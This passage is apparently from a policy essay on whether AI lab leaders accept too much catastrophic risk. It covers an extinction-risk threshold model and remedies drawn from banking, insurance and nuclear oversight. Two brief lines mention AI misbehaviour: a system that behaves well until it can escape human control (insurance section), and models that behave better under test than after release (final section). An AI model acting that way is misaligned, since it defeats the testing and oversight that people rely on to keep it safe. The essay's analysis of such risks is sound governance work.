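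Let W₀ be the total value of the future without this AI and W₁ its value if the AI arrives and all goes well. Extinction counts as zero. The planner allows the AI when (1 − p)W₁ > W₀, so the highest risk she accepts is

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

This is the earlier decision rule with B = W₁ − W₀, the gain from AI, and L = W₀, the future people would have had without it.

The answer depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have a lot. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive and set the well-being it brings at

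u = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

The number θ describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above 1, well-being can't exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people get.

The table shows the results when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and AI raises growth to 30%. The last column shows a variant in which AI is certain to cause extinction, but only later.

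| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | After 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 realistic, since most studies of individuals find them. The third result in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28%, which the formula confirms, although their text gives it as 0.0028%. Amodei's 25% is about 90 times the risk the planner would accept in that case. But the same formula gives a threshold of 25% when θ is about 1.07, which is also within the range they consider, so two sensible people who differ only in how much they value great wealth could disagree this widely.

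The low thresholds also depend on an assumption about how well off people already are. The results imply that present consumption in the model is about 47,000 times the survival minimum. With θ at 1.5, the ceiling on well-being is 2 and people today already have 1.99, so even limitless wealth could raise their well-being by less than half a percent. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, which seems closer to the truth, the highest acceptable risk would be about 6%, more than 20 times as high but still well below 25%.

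The planner in this model gains only consumption, whereas Amodei hopes for cures. Charles Jones, an economist whose 2024 model Growiec and Prettner build on, found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra spending. But Growiec and Prettner point out that a person may take chances with her own life because her children and neighbors would live on, and extinction would kill them too.

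They also suggest that the heads of frontier labs have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", or that competition may force them to gamble. For the first idea they cite only the leaders' public appearances and life stories. They didn't measure anyone's attitude to risk, so this is an impression, and the model can't confirm it. The model does show how much such a difference would matter if a few people with unusual preferences made the decision for everyone.

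### Putting the same question to both groups

Some researchers have asked insiders and the public the same questions, but never how much risk they would accept. YouGov found that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. In 2025 Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, and 56% of the experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. People who expect larger benefits should accept more risk, so the experts could accept more risk than the public without being more willing to take risks for the same expected benefit.

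Experts also disagree about the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried about a catastrophe. This difference in perceived risk doesn't show who would tolerate more risk.

Schuett and colleagues compared people in private companies, few of whom can have been heads of frontier labs, with other experts. Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, but agreement averaged 0.5 in companies and 1.33 elsewhere. The other experts also wanted to tie such thresholds to levels of unacceptable risk (0.70), while people in companies were neutral (−0.08). People in companies may tolerate more risk, or they may just dislike rules they would have to follow.

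To determine whether lab leaders accept more catastrophic risk than the public, a survey would have to state the probability of catastrophe rather than ask respondents to estimate it. Each respondent would read about an AI that has, say, a 5% chance of killing most people within 20 years and otherwise cures most diseases, then choose between allowing it and delaying it by ten years. The stated probability would vary between respondents, from perhaps 0.01% to 30%, and a group's typical threshold would be the probability at which half its members chose delay. Because both groups would be given the same range of odds and the same benefits, leaders' optimism about their own safeguards would affect the results much less.

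The survey would also need to vary the situation. In one version, every lab would stop if the respondent said no, and in another, rival labs would carry on. If leaders accepted far more risk than the public only when rivals carried on, the race would explain the difference. A third version could make the respondent a bystander with no shares in the company. If leaders then accepted no more risk than the public, their position would explain their tolerance for risk better than their character would.

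Six lab heads are too few to compare with the public, and each would have reasons to give an answer that looked good in public. Anonymous answers from founders and senior staff across the industry would be more useful. Suppose 30% of the public would accept a 5% risk of catastrophe and the true share among AI leaders is 45%. With several thousand members of the public in the sample, a survey would need about 90 leaders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The survey should also include AI researchers who turned down jobs at frontier labs, since they dropped out at the first stage of selection. Newly appointed leaders should be questioned again a few years later to see whether the job had changed their attitude to risk.

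## Governance that could offset a leader's appetite for risk

The right remedy depends on why a leader takes risks. A large enough penalty could deter a leader who sees the danger and accepts it. The same penalty may do little to deter an overconfident leader, because she doesn't expect to incur it. A leader who would like to slow down but fears falling behind her rivals needs a rule that binds them too.

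The filters also need different corrections. The table's last row covers the job itself, which can change a leader's conduct after she has passed every filter.

| Stage | Why it may favor risk | Remedies that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a lab | People who see the least danger are likeliest to build | Public limits, compulsory insurance |
| Raising money | Investors gain from gambles but don't pay for harm to outsiders | Liability, compulsory insurance |
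| Promotion | Lucky risk-takers look skilled | Attentive boards, screening |
| Keeping the post | Some leaders answer to nobody who wants caution | Independent directors, risk officers, a peer body |
| The job itself | Pay and competition reward speed | Deferred pay, limits on every lab |

### Independent directors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act and new stock-exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee with no insiders. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used the change to test whether independent directors restrain overconfident chief executives.

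The study used executives' stock options to measure confidence, as the promotion studies did, and compared how companies with more and less confident leaders changed after 2002. A weak economy should have made both groups cut back, so a larger cut by the more confident group would suggest that the new rules had an effect.

An earlier version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), gives detailed results from about 22,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1992 and 2012. Before the law, more confident executives invested more than others in the same industry. Afterward this link was about three-quarters weaker, or 63% weaker when each company was compared with its own past. Risk also fell, as measured by how strongly a company's share price moves with the market. The average company scores about 1 on this measure, and the score for companies run by the most confident quarter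 of executives fell by 0.11 relative to the rest.

The directors don't seem to have achieved this by blocking good projects. Before the law, an executive's confidence had no clear relationship with her company's market value. Afterward, the relationship was positive, and confident executives' acquisitions destroyed less value over the long run.

The best evidence that the law caused these changes is that confident executives at companies that already met its main requirements mostly did not change their behavior. However, only about 7,500 observations had the necessary data on boards, and a real change is harder to detect in a smaller sample. The technology crash of 2000 to 2002 may also have made some executives more cautious just before the law took effect.

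Part of the improvement in profits may have been cosmetic. Wisconsin School of Business' *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (2015) describes a study in which, after the law, companies with overconfident leaders were more likely than others to inflate profits through accounting adjustments. Those adjustments can't explain why these companies invested less. Companies may also respond to such a law by changing how they pay or otherwise control executives. In *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, Kay and Vojtech (2015) concluded that these responses looked more like attempts to find the best mix of controls than attempts by executives to protect themselves.

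A director can be independent of the chief executive and still want her to take big risks. In the earlier startup example, the risky plan was worth about $17 million more to the company than the cautious one, but it exposed outsiders to a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage. A diligent director who served only the shareholders would vote for it. Banerjee and colleagues counted the law as a success largely because shareholders gained, so their results don't show that independent directors would protect anyone else.

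Evidence from banking suggests that independent directors might not offset a leader's appetite for risk. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found in 2012 that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the financial crisis. Before the crisis, shareholders had rewarded the risks that later ruined some of these banks. Directors therefore need independence, a duty to the public, and somebody who can enforce that duty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have a duty of this kind, though employees and founders can make it hard to act on.

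Independent directors can do even less where one person controls the votes, as at Meta and SpaceX. American stock exchanges don't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. Where a board does choose the next leader, it can correct for the promotion filter by learning how a candidate got her results. UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist* recommends limiting how many boards a director sits on and watching candidates in their daily work.

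### Risk officers who don't make the decisions

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Managers take risks and answer for them. Risk officers estimate those risks independently and challenge the managers, and internal auditors check whether both groups did their work. A risk officer shouldn't also approve the loans she checks, because she would then be judging her own decisions. This arrangement could help offset a leader's overconfidence because someone else estimates the risk.

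Evidence from the financial crisis supports the idea that governance can offset a leader's appetite for risk. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Another study found that banks did better when the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive. But cautious chief executives are more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the differences between banks may partly reflect the chief executives' caution.

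AI companies have adopted little of this, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to grade the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risk. The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, was 20%. Scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The table shows the five frontier labs in the study.

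| Lab | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Body that challenges management | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |

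Even the companies with better scores have gaps in their oversight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models, so the officer may be making decisions that a risk officer should be checking. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

A risk officer also needs a limit to enforce. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risks without saying how to measure them. If a leader can decide after the tests what counts as severe, the company's limit is whatever level of risk she is willing to accept.

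The scores measure what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. But lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best governance practice from each of the other 11 would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow many of these practices from banks and airlines, whereas measuring the risk of a new model may require methods that don't exist yet.

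A leader may dismiss a risk officer whose advice she dislikes. Paul Moore, a senior risk manager at the British bank HBOS, warned that the bank was growing too fast and lost his job. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. The protection a risk officer provides therefore depends on whether the board must approve the officer's dismissal and whether the leader controls the board.

### Pay that arrives later

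Deferral means a company pays part of a bonus years after a manager earns it. Clawback lets the company take back money it has already paid. European regulators required both at banks after the financial crisis. The aim is to discourage gambles that look good this year but fail in the next few.

Before the crisis, bankers could keep the profits from such gambles. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took out about $2.4 billion through bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, before both banks collapsed. Clawback can work once the harm is visible. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or canceled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay.

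It is less clear that later pay prevents the harm. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found in 2011 that banks did no better in the financial crisis, and perhaps did worse, when their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to the share price. These executives mostly kept their shares and lost large sums, which suggests that they hadn't seen the danger. Other researchers found that banks were less likely to get into trouble when more of the chief executive's wealth was in pensions and deferred pay, which she could lose if the bank failed. Such pay gives her less to gain from a spectacular success, but the link may also arise because cautious executives prefer to be paid this way.

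Deferring a leader's pay makes little difference when the catastrophe would kill her too. The earlier example, in which a private benefit of 4 raised a lab leader's acceptance threshold from 5% to about 21%, assumed that she received the benefit only if things went well. If she can sell her shares and enjoy the money before a catastrophe, she still gains 5 from success but loses 15 instead of 19 in a catastrophe, so her threshold rises to 5/20, or 25%. Deferral would bring it back to about 21%, whereas cutting the private benefit from 4 to 1 would lower it to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

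Founders' wealth mostly comes from shares they already own, which an employer can't claw back like a bonus. American securities rules require listed companies to recover some executive pay, but only after a company corrects its accounts, so releasing a dangerous model wouldn't trigger a recovery.

### Approving the people at the top

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, regulators must approve anyone who takes a top post at a bank. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, so that failures can be traced to a person rather than a committee. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize her for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

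In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers and Certification Regime had improved individual behavior. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the answer doesn't show whether they took less risk. Penalties have been modest. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job for another three years.

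Regulators consider a candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, but don't screen for a bold temperament. They also sometimes misjudge candidates. In 2010, under an earlier system, Britain's regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, to chair the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the regulator's successor found a £1.5 billion shortfall in the bank's capital.

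A test of risk attitude would be even less reliable. In the Dutch experiment, people's ratings of their own appetite for risk barely matched their choices in a lottery, and neither measure concerned catastrophes. Candidates for a powerful job would also know which answers to give. Suppose one candidate in ten accepts far too much risk, and a test flags 70% of these people, misses the other 30%, and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Only 28% of the candidates it flagged would accept far too much risk.

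Even a more accurate test could be unfair, because it would bar a person for a disposition she may never have acted on. A government could also use it to keep out executives it disliked. If the job makes people bolder, a test before the appointment would miss the problem. It makes more sense to examine conduct, such as whether a candidate hid a bad safety result or overruled colleagues without hearing them, though this record would still not show how she would act when the stakes were much higher.

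Personal liability applies to every leader, so it doesn't require a test. It should deter a leader who knows she is taking an excessive risk. But an overconfident leader believes a disaster won't happen, so she doesn't expect the penalty.

### Compulsory insurance

An overconfident founder may ignore the threat of ordinary lawsuits, and a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Trout argues that insurance can correct both problems. An insurer charges according to its own estimate of the danger, and the company pays the premium before anything goes wrong.

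Compulsory insurance could change the company's decision in the startup example. After allowing for its own possible destruction, the company valued the risky plan at $49.5 million and the cautious plan at $33 million. Suppose the law required $2 billion of cover for the accident and the insurer charged the average cost of claims. At a 1% chance of an accident, the premium would be $20 million, leaving the risky plan worth $29.5 million, so the company would choose the cautious plan. A founder who privately put the chance at 0.1% would make the same choice, because she would still have to pay the same premium.

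Few labs would buy enough insurance voluntarily. Trout points out that people who are optimistic or comfortable with risk tend to buy less than they should. The founders who most need correcting would therefore be the least likely to buy it. The largest companies could also insure themselves through a subsidiary, which would share the parent's interests. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, the failure of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war.

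Trout therefore proposes requiring only companies at the frontier to buy cover for a list of specific catastrophes, with a limit of at least about $2 billion. They would have to buy it from an insurer with a high credit rating, and not from their own subsidiaries. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide cover much above $500 million. The labs could then form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government could make insurance companies share the risk.

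An insurer can also set conditions, inspect customers and pay for safety research. According to Trout, insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the pandemic surprised them. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so an insurer might have to base its premium on a lab's size and the uses of its models. Such a premium would discourage a lab from growing but wouldn't reward it for being careful.

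Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Even a yearly premium of 10% of that limit would be only $2 billion, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value when it listed. That may not be enough to change the largest labs' plans, so an insurer's power to inspect labs and refuse cover could matter more than the premium.

Insurance can't cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible for stolen or misused models, but less certain for a system that behaves well until it can escape human control. Trout also suggests that governments could charge labs for uninsurable risks.

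Some evidence suggests that overconfident leaders learn from liability. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, and that these executives seemed to behave more moderately after being sued. A lab leader may not get a second chance after a catastrophe, which is a reason to charge her for the risk beforehand.

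### A peer body in the nuclear industry

American owners of nuclear plants learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade one another's plants. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. The plants already had liability cover from another insurer before the accident, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent it.

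INPO's most forceful intervention was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In 1984 INPO inspectors told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant's performance was declining. After another inspection a year later, they gave it their lowest grade. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after reports that its operators slept on shift. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

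The company blamed the operators, but INPO held the company's executives responsible. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board that senior managers had been defensive and had ignored repeated warnings. He noted that operators had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to show the letter to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the regulator.

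The documents show a more open process than the one Trout describes, in which INPO leaked damaging information to the regulator to get the two top executives fired. Austin (1988), the company's president, sent the letter to the regulator himself on January 29, adding that he thought it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group TMIA. In March the regulator recorded in *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) that the chief executive, James Everett, would retire after the annual meeting. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced that he would stay on the board and chair its executive committee.

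The timing suggests that INPO helped force the changes, but it had powerful support. The regulator had already closed the plant, and the co-owners and insurer had money at stake. INPO had complained for more than three years before Austin left, and an AI lab could release several generations of models in that time.

The case also shows that extra monitors can make matters worse. The company had put six outside engineers in the control room to improve the operators' conduct. The operators resented them, and Pate thought this probably made the operators behave worse. But when managers failed to act, the engineers told the regulator what was happening. Pate later warned that the company planned so many new committees and advisers that its own managers would seem less responsible for safety.

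For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Trout thinks has a very long way to go. A mutual insurer could strengthen it, since each lab would pay for the others' accidents and could vote on the mutual's board. But the voters would be lab leaders, who were selected in many of the same ways, and they won't correct one another if they all underestimate the same danger.

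### Auditors, laws and access before release

The US government has begun to ask labs for some of these controls. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

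Outside auditors can do their work without knowing whether a leader is bold or timid, but they must be independent. Esther Duflo and colleagues showed the importance of independence in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and those factories polluted less.

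None of the 12 AI companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues committed to letting outside evaluators write reports without interference. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. A lab could pass such a review by following an inadequate plan.

California and the European Union have made some controls compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own plan. In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the AI Office a plan that meets set criteria. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

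A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. They also say it is unclear what would count as a violation in California. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company worth $2 trillion. The European approach is stronger in this respect because officials set some of the criteria and the fines increase with the company's size.

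Only someone with the power to stop a release could directly overrule a determined leader. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

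This shows that a government can stop a frontier lab without removing its leader or controlling its votes, but not that officials stopped the right models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge its standards. Checks before release also come too late for dangers that arise while a lab is training a model or using it internally.

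### Agreements among labs

Without an agreement among labs, safety standards can fall at all of them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry.

A joint promise to delay better products is risky under competition law because it restricts competition, even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap work would be unsafe. The Court said that such an argument should be made to Congress. Sharing safety research is much easier to defend than agreeing to release models later.

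In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may fail, because leaders can support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out. It could still make them more careful about discussing a pause.

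Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law imposing the limit would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. Trout makes a similar case for compulsory insurance, which could give labs a lawful way to police one another's safety.

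### When caution does harm

Every remedy that slows a lab also delays whatever good its models would do. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. A delay that merely let a less careful rival go first would lose the same number of lives and increase the danger.

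Officials also make mistakes. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know whom to blame, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter American drug rules had more than halved the number of new drugs, though his critics doubted that the rules caused all the decline. With AI, officials could be too permissive instead, because fear of China gives them a reason to approve a model they think is dangerous.

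Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. A premium of $200 million a year would be a small expense for Google but could prevent a startup from training a frontier model. Fewer independent labs would weaken the unilateralist's curse, but would also leave the technology to the leaders the existing filters selected, with fewer competitors to replace them. Exempting small companies that don't build frontier models would protect most startups without letting a new frontier lab avoid the rules.

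### Which remedies work for any leader

The table ranks the remedies by how little knowledge of a leader's character they require. A high rank doesn't mean a remedy is better overall, since one that applies equally to all leaders can still be weak.

| Rank | Remedy | What others need to know about the leader | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public limits and the power to stop a release | Nothing | Officials who misjudge the model or want it released anyway |
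| 2 | Compulsory insurance | Almost nothing | A premium too small to matter, or a risk of extinction |
| 3 | Independent risk officers and auditors | Whether she is hiding information | A leader who can dismiss or ignore them |
| 4 | Independent directors | Whether they can trust her judgment and her reports | A controlling vote, or shareholders who want risk |
| 5 | A peer body | How she responds to criticism | Peers who share her optimism |
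| 6 | Deferred pay and personal liability | Whether she fears the penalty | Great wealth or overconfidence |
| 7 | Screening for risk attitude | Her tolerance for catastrophic risk | The lack of a valid test |

Independent directors rank above deferred pay because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act appears to have restrained overconfident executives without anyone having to identify which executives were overconfident. Directors rank below risk officers and auditors because a board often has to decide whether to believe the chief executive, while an auditor can examine the tests directly.

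The first two remedies require officials to judge a model or a company instead of a person. That is also hard, and some models may behave better during a test than after release. But while officials can't repeatedly test how a leader would choose in a catastrophe, they can repeat a test of a model, ask a second team to run it, and hold back the model if the results disagree.
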